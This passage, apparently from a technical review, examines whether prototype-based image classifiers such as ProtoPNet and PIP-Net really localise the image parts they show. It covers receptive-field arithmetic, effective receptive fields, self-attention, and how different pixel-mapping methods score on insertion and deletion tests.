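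The purity scores fit this reading. Purity, as before, is the share of a prototype's ten best matches that show the same body part. These are averages on test photographs of birds:

| Model | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net before class labels | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net before class labels | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

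With the same type of backbone, PIP-Net improves on ProtoPNet's prototype purity by 0.19. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt adds another 0.28. With ResNet, the training stage designed to reflect human perception produces less pure prototypes than ProtoPNet does. Purity rises by about a third of the scale once class labels are added to the training, although Nauta and colleagues see class-based training as the main cause of the problem. Labels can evidently help a prototype represent a single body part, provided that the alignment loss is still applied.

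PIP-Net also divides the image more finely than ProtoPNet, into 28 by 28 positions with ResNet instead of the usual 7 by 7. A finer grid makes it easier to place a 32-pixel patch on the centre of a labelled part, as purity requires.

Nauta and colleagues also ran a less selective test on PartImageNet, a dataset of 158 classes with outlined object parts. They counted every patch in which a prototype was clearly present, not only the best ten. On average, 92 per cent of a prototype's patches overlapped the same part. Overlapping a part is easier than covering its centre, but this is still good evidence that the prototypes correspond to object parts. It doesn't show that the patches look alike. The model's accuracy was 85 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

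### Three models under one protocol

Schlinge and colleagues removed the differences in backbone and grid. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ResNet-50 backbone, 7 by 7 positions and photometric alterations for all. The results on birds are averages of four runs. A prototype counts as active if it scores more than a tenth of the highest score in the image:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes in the model | Active per image |
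|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 | 1,892 | 1,262 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 |

PIP-Net is still the most accurate of the three models and has by far the fewest active prototypes. But its accuracy is 8 percentage points below the 82.0 per cent that Nauta and colleagues reported with ResNet-50, and Schlinge and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the coarser grid. All three models fell short of their published accuracy, so the comparison shows how they perform in a shared setting rather than at their best.

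Chen and colleagues proposed pruning as a remedy for background prototypes. Pruning removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, but the pruned model's prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before.

The most important result for the similarity assumption is that all the models had low body-part consistency over the whole test set, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. Schlinge and colleagues point out that purity covers only the ten nearest images, and conclude that a prototype that seems coherent in one photograph usually represents several things across the test set.

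Their formula may exaggerate the problem, because it seems to average over all parts that a prototype ever covers. If so, a prototype that covers the beak in every photograph and the tail in just one would score about 50 per cent. Still, the contrast with purity is a reason not to judge a prototype by its best matches.

Schlinge and colleagues also changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue slightly and together, and added noise, blur and compression. PIP-Net's matches moved least. Since its alignment loss trains it to ignore photometric changes, this mainly confirms that the training worked. It doesn't show that a prototype's matches look alike to people, because a prototype that matches both suns and dogs could pass the same test.

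### Colour in a branch of its own

LucidPPN addresses the ambiguity of a patch by processing colour separately. One branch, a ConvNeXt, receives a greyscale copy of the photograph. The other receives a colour copy shrunk to the size of the feature map and processes each pixel on its own, so it can't detect shapes or textures. Each branch produces a map of scores between 0 and 1 for every prototype, and the model multiplies the two maps position by position.

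Suppose a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture and 0.2 for colour. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of 0.18, and the user can see that the head had the right form but the wrong colour. ProtoPNet would give only one low score, without showing why it was low. Because the multiplication comes before the search for the highest value, form and colour have to match in the same place.

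The separation of colour from shape and texture isn't complete, because greyscale images keep differences in lightness. The greyscale value is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. On a scale from 0 to 255, pure red becomes 76 and pure green 150, so the two remain distinguishable. A green of 130 would also become 76 and look the same as the red. Two wings with the same pattern in light and dark plumage will therefore differ in the branch for shape and texture, although a person might call that a difference in colour.

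Pach and colleagues also assign each prototype to a fixed body part. A separate network, PDiscoNet, learns from the class labels to divide the birds into parts, and a loss term aligns the prototypes with the resulting part masks. For example, the first prototype of every species might represent the head and the second the legs. A user can then compare two species part by part, which ProtoPNet's unordered prototypes don't allow.

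Of these attempts to change the training, LucidPPN has the most direct evidence from people. In a user study, participants who saw its explanations identified the correct class more accurately than participants who saw PIP-Net's. The study tests whether the explanations are useful, and only indirectly whether the matched patches look alike. LucidPPN's explanations also include a drawing of a bird with the parts marked and a bar of typical colours, and either could have helped participants even if the matches were no better.

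### Fixed prototypes

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) instead drops all the extra loss terms and trains with ordinary cross-entropy alone. It permanently assigns five channels to each class, for a total of 1,000 for the bird classes. As in PIP-Net, the model applies a softmax across the channels at each position, then keeps each channel's highest value over all positions. It scales the resulting vector z to length one and compares it with a fixed target vector a for each class, which is 1/√5 in the class's own five channels and 0 elsewhere. The class score is −‖z − a‖.

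Training towards this target encourages a class to use all its prototypes. The cosine similarity between z and the target is 1 when z is spread evenly over the five correct channels, but only 1/√5, or 0.45, when everything is in one channel. Because the softmax makes the channels compete at each position, the easiest way to raise all five is for each to peak at a different place in the image. On bird photographs, 77 per cent of the possible variety in position was lost without the softmax, because several prototypes of a class peaked at the same spot, compared with 1.7 per cent with it.

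Prototypes that match different places in an image may still match irrelevant ones. With ten prototypes per class instead of five, some settled on the background. Cross-entropy also doesn't reward matches for looking alike. As with ProtoPNet's losses, a leaf that appears with only one species can help identify that species as well as its head can.

Carretero and colleagues compare the models on birds using the consistency and stability scores of Huang and colleagues. They took some of the figures from earlier papers and calculated the others:

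| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 50.5 | 75.9 |

All three newer models have clearly better part scores than ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's purity of 0.93 counts only the best matches, so its consistency of about 50 per cent is a useful correction.

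LucidPPN, which learns from part masks, has the highest consistency, and PIP-Net, which learns from altered views, has the highest stability. Each does best on the score closest to its own training. OPAL comes second on both without training for either, though its lead over PIP-Net in consistency is too small to be meaningful. Neither score measures whether people find the matched patches alike. In Davoodi and colleagues' study, people's ranking of models differed from the ranking by consistency score, and users might also rank the models in this table differently.

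Accuracy is an even poorer guide. When Carretero and colleagues removed both the competition between channels and the step that keeps only the highest value, OPAL's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 85.0 per cent, while its consistency and stability each fell by more than 10 points.

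## Receptive field: which pixels a latent vector can depend on

Body-part scores and human ratings of a match are both based on the pixels around one position in the feature map. They describe the network's comparison only if the latent vector at that position represents those pixels, which is the localisation assumption. The network's architecture sets a first limit on this assumption because it determines the vector's receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect the vector. In a convolutional network, the receptive field follows from the sizes of the layers, so anyone can calculate it without running the network.

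### Width and spacing, layer by layer

It is enough to follow one row of pixels, since columns work the same way. Let r be the width of the receptive field of one position, and let j be the spacing, which is the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring positions. For the pixels themselves, both are 1. If a layer's sliding window is k positions wide (the kernel size) and moves s positions at a time (the stride), the layer changes the two numbers as follows:

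r ← r + (k − 1) × j, and then j ← j × s.

The window joins k neighbouring receptive fields. The first contributes r pixels, and each of the other k − 1 starts j pixels after the previous one, so it adds j more. Moving the window by s positions shifts it s × j pixels in the photograph, which is the new spacing.

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solve this recurrence for a whole network:

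r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁.

They also extend it to networks with several routes from input to output, such as ResNet. If the routes line up, the network's receptive field is the largest one among them.

VGG-16, one of the backbones that Chen and colleagues used, has a single path from input to output. Its 13 convolutional layers have windows three positions wide and a stride of 1. Its five pooling layers each keep the largest value in a window two positions wide and have a stride of 2.

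| Layers | Pixels added by each | Width r afterwards | Spacing j afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 convolutions | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Pooling | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 convolutions | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Pooling | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 convolutions | 8 | 40 | 4 |
| Pooling | 4 | 44 | 8 |
| 3 convolutions | 16 | 92 | 8 |
| Pooling | 8 | 100 | 16 |
| 3 convolutions | 32 | 196 | 16 |
| Pooling | 16 | 212 | 32 |

A convolution near the end widens the receptive field by sixteen times as many pixels as one at the start, because the pooling layers have increased the spacing between positions. The two layers that ProtoPNet adds have windows one position wide, so they don't widen it further. Each latent vector therefore has a receptive field 212 pixels wide, in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

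### At the borders

Near the edge of the photograph, part of the receptive field falls on padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers put around their input. Araujo and colleagues give formulas for the field's two ends. If we number the seven columns of the feature map from 0 to 6 and the pixels from 0 to 223, the field of column i in VGG-16 runs from pixel 32i − 90 to pixel 32i + 121. Only the part inside the photograph counts:

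| Column | Full field | Part inside the photograph | Width inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90 to 121 | 0 to 121 | 122 |
| 1 | −58 to 153 | 0 to 153 | 154 |
| 2 | −26 to 185 | 0 to 185 | 186 |
| 3 | 6 to 217 | 6 to 217 | 212 |
| 4 | 38 to 249 | 38 to 223 | 186 |
| 5 | 70 to 281 | 70 to 223 | 154 |
| 6 | 102 to 313 | 102 to 223 | 122 |

The heights follow the same pattern. A corner position can depend on 122 by 122 pixels, or about 30 per cent of the photograph, and the centre position on 212 by 212, or about 90 per cent. The average width is 162.3 pixels, which is 72.4 per cent of 224. Since the grid pairs every width with every height exactly once, the average area is 72.4 per cent squared, or 52.5 per cent of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues call this average the mean receptive field and report the same figure for VGG-16.

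If the photograph is cut into 49 equal tiles, one for each position, each tile covers 2 per cent of it. The average position can depend on about 26 times as many pixels as its tile contains. The tile is still in the right place, because the full receptive field of each VGG-16 position is centred on it.

### Whole-image receptive fields

VGG-16 has a small receptive field compared with later networks. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,507 for ResNet-152 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. A field centred on a corner tile has to be about 416 pixels wide to reach the far edge of a 224-pixel photograph, so in ResNet-50 even the corner positions can depend on every pixel. ResNet-34 has fewer layers than ResNet-50 but a wider field, 899 pixels by the recurrence, because two of every three convolutions in ResNet-50's blocks have windows only one position wide.

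Carmichael and colleagues found a mean receptive field of 100 per cent for most of the architectures used in earlier prototype models. All ten earlier models in their comparison on bird photographs have 100 per cent, including ProtoPNet with DenseNet-121, TesNet and ProtoTree. The lowest figure in earlier work is 52.5 per cent, for VGG-16, which Chen and colleagues tested. Carmichael and colleagues instead name VGG-19 as the lowest, at about 70 per cent. VGG-19 has three more convolutions than VGG-16, which widen the field to 268 pixels and raise the mean to 70.4 per cent.

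These models use backbones from general image classification, where a wide receptive field seems to help. Araujo and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of receptive field size. The networks they compared also differ in depth, width and much else, so they only conjecture that high accuracy requires a large field.

### What the receptive field rules out

Once a network is trained, pixels outside a latent vector's receptive field can't affect that vector. In VGG-16, for example, changing the rightmost 102 columns of pixels never changes the latent vector in the top left corner, whatever the photograph or the learned weights. During training, many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features by averages over a whole layer and so makes each feature depend on the whole image. After training, these averages are fixed numbers, so they no longer depend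 on the image.

For most positions, though, the guarantee excludes few pixels. At the central position in VGG-16 it excludes a border six pixels wide, and in ResNet-50 it excludes none.

The receptive field also doesn't show which pixels inside it matter. Two networks of the same design have the same receptive field even if one gives distant pixels almost no weight and the other weights all pixels evenly. Carmichael and colleagues write that existing prototype models "localize to the entire image", but a mean receptive field of 100 per cent shows only that each latent vector can depend on every pixel. They have a stronger case when they ask whether it is fair to say that only about 5 per cent of the input contributed, as ProtoPNet's boxes suggest. When the receptive field covers the whole image, the architecture doesn't support that 5 per cent claim, so the evidence for it has to come from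 measurements of the trained network.

### Why the centre counts most

The best defence of localisation in deep networks is that pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually influence the output far more than pixels near its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) give the standard argument for this in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They measure a pixel's influence by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the set of pixels whose influence is not negligible.

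A pixel influences the output along paths through the layers, and a pixel near the centre of the receptive field has more paths than one near the edge. In a network of three convolutional layers with windows three positions wide, a stride of 1 and every weight equal to 1, the receptive field is seven pixels wide. Across that width, the pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output, and in this simple network the gradient equals the number of paths. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the centre has 49 paths and each corner has one. With ten such layers, the field is 21 by 21 pixels, and the centre has about 80 million times as many paths as a corner.

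As layers accumulate, the counts approach the bell shape of a Gaussian distribution, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares the process to diffusion, with each layer spreading a pixel's intensity over its neighbours. For n layers with equal weights and windows k wide, the standard deviation in pixels is

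σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12).

With k = 3, the standard deviation is 2.6 pixels after ten layers and 5.2 after forty, while the full receptive field widens from 21 to 81 pixels. The effective field thus grows with the square root of the depth and takes up a smaller share of the full field's width as layers are added.

Real networks don't have equal weights. Luo and colleagues show that with random initial weights the gradients average zero, but their variance has the same bell shape. To include ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, they have to assume that its effect is independent of the weights. In their experiments on artificial networks, the effective width grew as the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Strides enlarge the effective field, while ResNet's skip connections, which let features bypass some layers, shrink it.

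### Measuring it in trained networks

To measure the effective receptive field, researchers set the gradient to 1 at the central position of the feature map and to 0 elsewhere, then pass it backwards through the network to the pixels. They repeat this for many images and average the results. *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) uses this method on the ImageNet validation set, before and after training the model.

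Luo and colleagues found that training enlarges the effective field. In a ResNet trained to label the parts of street scenes, the effective field's diameter grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150, within a full receptive field 505 pixels wide. In a second ResNet, which classified pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and had a full field of 74 by 74, the effective field also grew considerably but still did not fill the picture. Luo and colleagues conclude that much local information survives even after many convolutional layers, as the localisation assumption requires.

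An effective field that is small compared with the street-scene network's full field may still cover a large part of a bird photograph. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7 per cent of that network's 505 by 505 pixel field, but about 35 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

Measurements of VGG-16 give a similar figure. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) fits a Gaussian to the average gradient at the network's last feature map. The fit is close (R² of 0.99), and the Gaussian has a horizontal standard deviation of 31.8 pixels. If the vertical spread is the same, a position in the middle of the photograph gets only about 15 per cent of its average influence from its own 32-pixel tile. About 55 per cent comes from a 72-by-72-pixel box, the size Huang and colleagues use for their consistency score. The circle containing 95 per cent of the influence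 is about 156 pixels across and covers 38 per cent of the photograph.

The measurements therefore support a weak form of the localisation assumption, in which a latent vector depends mostly on a broad area around its position. They don't support the claim that the vector represents a single tile, or a bird's eye without the rest of the head. The measured networks were also trained for other tasks, and ProtoPNet trains its convolutional layers further. Since training can widen the effective receptive field, the measurements would have to be repeated on the finished prototype model.

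### Small on average, large in one photograph

Even the weak form holds only on average, while an explanation concerns one photograph. Luo and colleagues include a pixel in the effective field if its average influence is more than 4.55 per cent of the central pixel's. Suppose a distant pixel has as much influence as the central one in one photograph out of fifty, and none in the others. Its average influence is then 2 per cent of the central pixel's, so it falls outside the effective field despite its influence in that one photograph.

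Averaging signed gradients can also hide a pixel's influence. If a pixel raises the output in half the photographs and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, its gradients cancel. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, avoid this by averaging absolute values. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) sets negative gradients to zero before summing, which prevents cancellation but also leaves out every case in which a pixel lowers the output.

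The theory doesn't exclude such pixels either. Luo and colleagues point out that their result concerns convergence in distribution, so the total influence of a large region approaches its Gaussian value, but the influence of any single pixel can deviate from the Gaussian value at that pixel.

A gradient also describes only small changes. For example, a unit might output the amount by which its input exceeds 100, and zero otherwise. At an input of 50 its gradient is zero, but raising the input to 200 raises the output to 100. Similarly, making the sky slightly brighter might leave a latent vector unchanged, while adding a branch in that part of the sky might change it a lot.

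Distant pixels can have a large effect on the explanation even when they change the latent vector only slightly. If they shift each of the 128 entries in a ProtoPNet vector by a hundredth of its range, the squared distance of a perfect match rises from 0 to 0.0128 and, with ε at 0.0001, its similarity score falls from 9.2 to 4.4.

There is some evidence that networks use distant information of this kind. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes a network with one convolutional layer, followed by an operation that keeps only the largest value across the image. The network learned to classify a patch's location perfectly, even though this operation should make it ignore location. It used the padding, since a window that overlaps the border produces different values from one that doesn't. The paper reports that common convolutional architectures can exploit location in this way even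 far from the border. This doesn't show that a bird prototype depends on the bird's distance from the edge of the frame, but a Gaussian profile centred on the bird wouldn't rule it out.

### Self-attention

In a vision transformer, every latent vector can depend on the whole image after a single layer. The network cuts the photograph into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a vector, or token. A self-attention layer then updates each token with information from all the others. Leaving out some details, the update for token i is

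zᵢ ← zᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V zⱼ,

where V is a learned matrix and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The network computes each weight by comparing token i with token j. The sum includes every patch, however far away, and no weight is exactly zero. There is no window that widens layer by layer, and the receptive-field recurrence has nothing to calculate.

Networks may use this reach more in some layers than in others. A self-attention layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights. Raghu and colleagues used 5,000 images to measure the average distance, weighted by attention, between a patch and the patches each head attends to. In the lowest layers, some heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others attended across the image. In the highest layers, all heads attended across the image. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet, without pretraining on a larger dataset,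 did not learn local heads in the lower layers.

The effective receptive fields are consistent with this. In ResNet they grow gradually, while in the vision transformer they become much more global about halfway through the network. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) also found that gradient-based fields broaden from layer to layer in trained transformers, but not in untrained ones. In Raghu and colleagues' measurements, a token still depends strongly on its own patch, because the first term of the update, zᵢ, passes the old vector on. This dependence was far weaker when they measured the field before that term was added.

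In a second test by Raghu and colleagues, the transformer looked more local than ResNet, the reverse of the gradient result. They took the vectors at one position of the final layer for many images. To find which part of the images that position corresponded to, they compared how similar the images were in those vectors with how similar they were in each patch of pixels. The transformer's tokens corresponded best to their own patch, although tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. ResNet's vectors corresponded about equally well to a broad range of patches.

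One possible reason is that the second test compares vectors with raw pixels. A ResNet vector that represents "wing" but discards the exact colours would correspond poorly to the wing's pixels, even if it depended on no others. The result still counts against inferring from the receptive field alone that convolutional prototypes localise better than transformer prototypes, because a token can depend on the entire image and still mostly describe its own patch.

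*MFil-Mamba* (2026) compares the effective receptive fields of more recent backbones. DeiT-S, which ProtoPFormer uses, has a global field that is strongest at the centre. Swin-T has a local field, because Swin transformers restrict each self-attention layer to a window. Carmichael and colleagues nevertheless list a mean receptive field of 100 per cent for a prototype model with a larger Swin backbone, because information can pass between windows over several layers.

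The reach of self-attention may help explain some odd activation maps in prototype models. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows an ordinary ProtoPNet on a DINOv2 transformer whose strongest activations, for two example photographs, lie mostly on the background. A token over empty sky can carry information about a bird elsewhere in the image, so a match there doesn't necessarily mean that the network used the sky, and the activation map can't show whether it did. Another prototype model with the same backbone mostly highlighted parts of the object, so training and model design also affect where the matches fall.

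The question applies to current models too. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) represents features such as horns by sets of vectors and matches them to the tokens of a frozen pretrained transformer. It describes its explanations as faithful because they come directly from the matches used in the classification. They are faithful to the tokens, but the transformer has already mixed information from across the photograph into those tokens, so a match with the tokens over a gazelle's horns doesn't by itself show that the pixels of the horns produced it.

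## Turning a latent position into an image region

The network finds a prototype at one of 49 grid positions, but the user sees a box or a heat map on a photograph. A rule called the pixel-space mapping converts the position into that image region. The classification doesn't use this rule, so researchers can replace it in a finished model and change the explanation the user sees without changing any class scores.

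To compare the rules, suppose a ProtoPNet with a VGG-16 backbone receives a photograph of a bird whose head is in the upper right. The activation map for a head prototype is 4.0 at row 1, column 5 of the grid, counting from 0, and 0.5 at each of the other 48 positions.

### Enlarging the activation map

Chen and colleagues upsample the 7 by 7 map, enlarging it to 224 by 224 pixels with bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the grid values. They then draw the smallest box that contains the highest 5 per cent of the enlarged values. In the example, these values form a rounded blob over the bird's head, and the box is about 55 pixels on each side, or 6 per cent of the photograph's area.

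The rule uses no information about the layers, so the box would be the same with a ResNet-50 backbone, whose latent vectors can depend on every pixel. Carmichael and colleagues also object that interpolation makes the map look more detailed than it is. It turns 49 scores into 50,176 values, one per pixel, and a non-expert may mistake each value for a measurement at that pixel.

Near-ties between scores cause a further problem. If row 5, column 1 also scored 4.0, the highest 5 per cent would form two smaller blobs in opposite parts of the photograph. The box around them would cover 56 per cent of the photograph, although the network uses only one of the two scores. ProtoTree avoids this by setting every score except the highest to zero before enlarging the map, as Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

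### Swapping rows and columns

Upsampling assumes that a position in the grid matches the same relative position in the photograph. Swapping the rows and columns of the feature map, as in the earlier example from Carmichael and colleagues, moves the value of 4.0 to row 5, column 1. The class scores stay the same, but the box now lands in the lower left, perhaps on a twig. The blob is as smooth as before and the box is the same size, so the picture looks just as credible, and a user might conclude that the network recognises the species by the twig.

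The network in this thought experiment is contrived, and in VGG-16 the receptive field of each position is centred on the corresponding tile. The example shows only that upsampling depends on this alignment but includes no test for it.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, give a counterexample with only two convolutional layers. Both use a 3 by 3 filter with a weight of 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else. Only the top left pixel of the 3 by 3 input image is active. The first layer moves this activity to the centre, and the second, which has a stride of 2, moves it to the bottom right of a 2 by 2 output. Upsampling then highlights the bottom right of the image, although the activity came from the top left.

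Wolf and colleagues' conclusion that there is no spatial relation between pixels and latent features is too strong. These layers only shift the picture, and the active pixel still lies within the receptive field of the position it activates. A trained network is also unlikely to put all its weight in one corner of every window. But depending on the weights, the source of a feature can lie anywhere in the receptive field, which in VGG-16 extends about 105 pixels from the centre of the tile in each direction.

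### Painting the receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues propose a rule that takes the architecture into account. They start with a blank map and assign each of the 49 scores to all the pixels in the exact receptive field of its position. Where fields overlap, they keep the highest score at each pixel, just as the network keeps only the highest score for each prototype.

In the example, the receptive field at row 1, column 5 covers the top 154 rows and the rightmost 154 columns. Every pixel in this square gets 4.0, and the rest get 0.5. The square covers 47 per cent of the photograph, so it probably contains much of the bird as well as its head. Pixels outside it cannot have affected the winning latent vector. Swapping rows and columns would not move the square, because the rule traces every operation between the pixels and the feature map. In Wolf and colleagues' counterexample, the rule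 would highlight the whole image, which is correct but uninformative.

The software also multiplies each painted score by a bell-shaped weight that is highest at the centre of the field, because central pixels usually matter more. The weighting is mild, since the weight at the corner of a field is still 78 per cent of its central value. Carmichael and colleagues report that the weighting hardly changes the heat maps, but it does determine the order of pixels within a field, and their main test depends on that order.

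### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Attribution methods use the trained weights to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the winning score. They can therefore distinguish between pixels within the same receptive field.

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, developed prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which sends a prototype's similarity score backwards through the network and divides it up along the way:

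1. The winning position gets the whole score, for example 4.0, and the other positions get nothing.
2. Each entry of the latent vector at that position gets a share proportional to 1/(Δ² + ε), where Δ is the difference between the entry and the same entry of the prototype. If there were only two entries, with squared differences of 0.0001 and 0.01 and an ε of 0.0001, they would get 3.92 and 0.08.
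3. In each convolutional layer, the inputs to a unit get its share in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, they get three quarters, one quarter and nothing.
4. At the first layer, a special rule that allows for the range of possible pixel values gives the shares to the pixels.

The choices made in these steps affect the result. Step 2 gives the most credit to entries that agree closely, even if both values are near zero because a feature is missing from both images. Step 3 ignores everything that lowered a unit's output.

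SmoothGrad, a simpler method, averages the gradient of the winning score over several noisy copies of the photograph, which evens out erratic values. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value. The product estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were set to zero.

Wolf and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. For pixel i out of n, the value is

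ψᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S of other pixels, and f(S) is the network's output when all pixels outside S have a fixed baseline value. The formula averages the effect of adding the pixel over all possible orders. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and its squared distance to a prototype is 1.0 with neither pixel, 0.4 with only A, 0.9 with only B and 0 with both. Pixel A lowers the distance by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.9 if it comes second, or 0.75 on average. For B the average is 0.25. Together they account for the whole drop of 1.0.

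Shapley values satisfy conditions that upsampling violates. A pixel with no effect gets a value of zero, a pixel with an effect gets a nonzero value, and the values add up to the change in the output. Computing them exactly means trying every subset of pixels, and a photograph of 50,176 pixels has far too many. Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, approximates the values but still takes about 90 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. They also drop the logarithm from the similarity score, so their networks differ slightly from the original ProtoPNet.

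For birds and dogs, their maps spread over the whole image. Contours and body parts stand out, but much of the background also contributes, so there is no compact region to crop as a picture of the prototype. On chest X-rays, one of their networks produced more localized maps.

The three types of mapping treat the invented activation map very differently:

| | Upsampling | Receptive field | Attribution |
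|---|---|---|---|
| Region shown with VGG-16 | 6% of the photograph | 47% | Some pixels within that 47% |
| Region shown with ResNet-50 | 6% | 100% | Some pixels anywhere |
| Effect of swapping rows and columns | Region moves to the wrong place | None | None |
| Depends on the trained weights beyond the 49 scores | No | No | Yes |

### Adding pixels back

The true contribution of each pixel in a trained network is unknown, so researchers test a mapping by changing the pixels it ranks highest. Gautam and colleagues adapted the relevance ordering test for prototypes. The test starts with random noise and replaces it with pixels from the real photograph, the most relevant first. The faster the prototype's similarity score rises, the better the ranking.

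They ran the test on 50 photographs of stop signs, and PRP raised the score faster than upsampling did. They also found that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes scored highly even on pure noise. The test is a weak check of the mapping for such prototypes, because their scores can hardly rise.

Carmichael and colleagues used the same test to compare their mapping with upsampling and, on ResNets, with PRP. Their version of PixPNet cuts some backbones off at an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller. The last three columns give the percentage of pixels needed to recover the original score:

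| Backbone and last layer used | Mean receptive field (%) | Receptive-field mapping | Upsampling | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 13.0 | 84.1 | – |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 32.0 | 55.5 | – |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 43.4 | 92.9 | – |
| ResNet-18, second stage | 15.4 | 4.1 | 96.8 | 25.4 |
| ResNet-50, third stage | 69.8 | 72.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

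The receptive-field mapping performs best in every comparison, but the measure particularly favours it. Once the winning position's receptive field is fully restored, the latent vector there has exactly its original value, regardless of the noise elsewhere in the image. A mapping that highlights receptive fields is therefore almost certain to recover the score early when the fields are small. In VGG-13, a full field at the fourth pooling layer is 76 pixels wide and covers 11.5 per cent of the photograph, close to the observed 13.0 per cent. The small excess is probably because the bell-shaped weights rank the centres of neighbouring fields above the edges of the winning one.

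Upsampling may find most of the important pixels early but need 84.1 per cent of the photograph because it leaves a few at the edge of the field until late. A second measure from the same experiment, the average score over the whole process, supports this. On its scale, 0 is the score of the random image and 1 is the original score. For VGG-13, the receptive-field mapping gets 0.97 and upsampling 0.88, a much smaller difference than on the first measure.

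The bell-shaped weights also complicate the result, because the test scores depend on both the exact receptive field and an approximate assumption about which of its pixels matter. Without the weights, all pixels in a field would rank equally and the test would add them in an arbitrary order. Carmichael and colleagues say the weights improve the scores, especially for large fields.

The test also ranks the other two methods inconsistently. On the second measure, PRP scores higher than upsampling with ResNet-18 (0.95 to 0.88) but lower with ResNet-50 (0.34 to 0.42). Gautam and colleagues' finding that PRP is better may therefore not hold for every network.

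### Taking pixels away

In their deletion test, Xu-Darme and colleagues blacken the most relevant pixels in steps, up to 2 per cent of the image, and average the fraction of the similarity score that remains at the original position. An average of 1 means that the deleted pixels had no effect, so lower is better. In a longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), they explain that they stop at 2 per cent to avoid testing the network on images unlike any it was trained on.

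These are the results for the matched regions in test photographs, with a ResNet-50 backbone unless the table names another:

| Model and photographs | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds, VGG-19 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
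| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Both attribution methods beat upsampling in every case. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds with ResNet-50, upsampling achieves about two thirds of PRP's improvement over random order, but for ProtoTree on uncropped birds it achieves only about a tenth. On cars, the figure is just under a quarter for both models. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping helps upsampling because the bird fills more of the image and is harder to miss, and the results for cars are consistent with this. The original ProtoPNet's boxes were drawn on cropped photographs, so they are probably better than the ProtoTree results suggest, though still worse than PRP's.

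The levels for the two models are hard to compare because the models compute similarity differently. ProtoTree's score, exp(−d²), changes slowly near a perfect match, while ProtoPNet's logarithmic score drops steeply there. ProtoPNet's score falls to a fifth of its perfect-match value at a squared distance of about 0.19 (with ε at 0.0001), and ProtoTree's at about 1.61.

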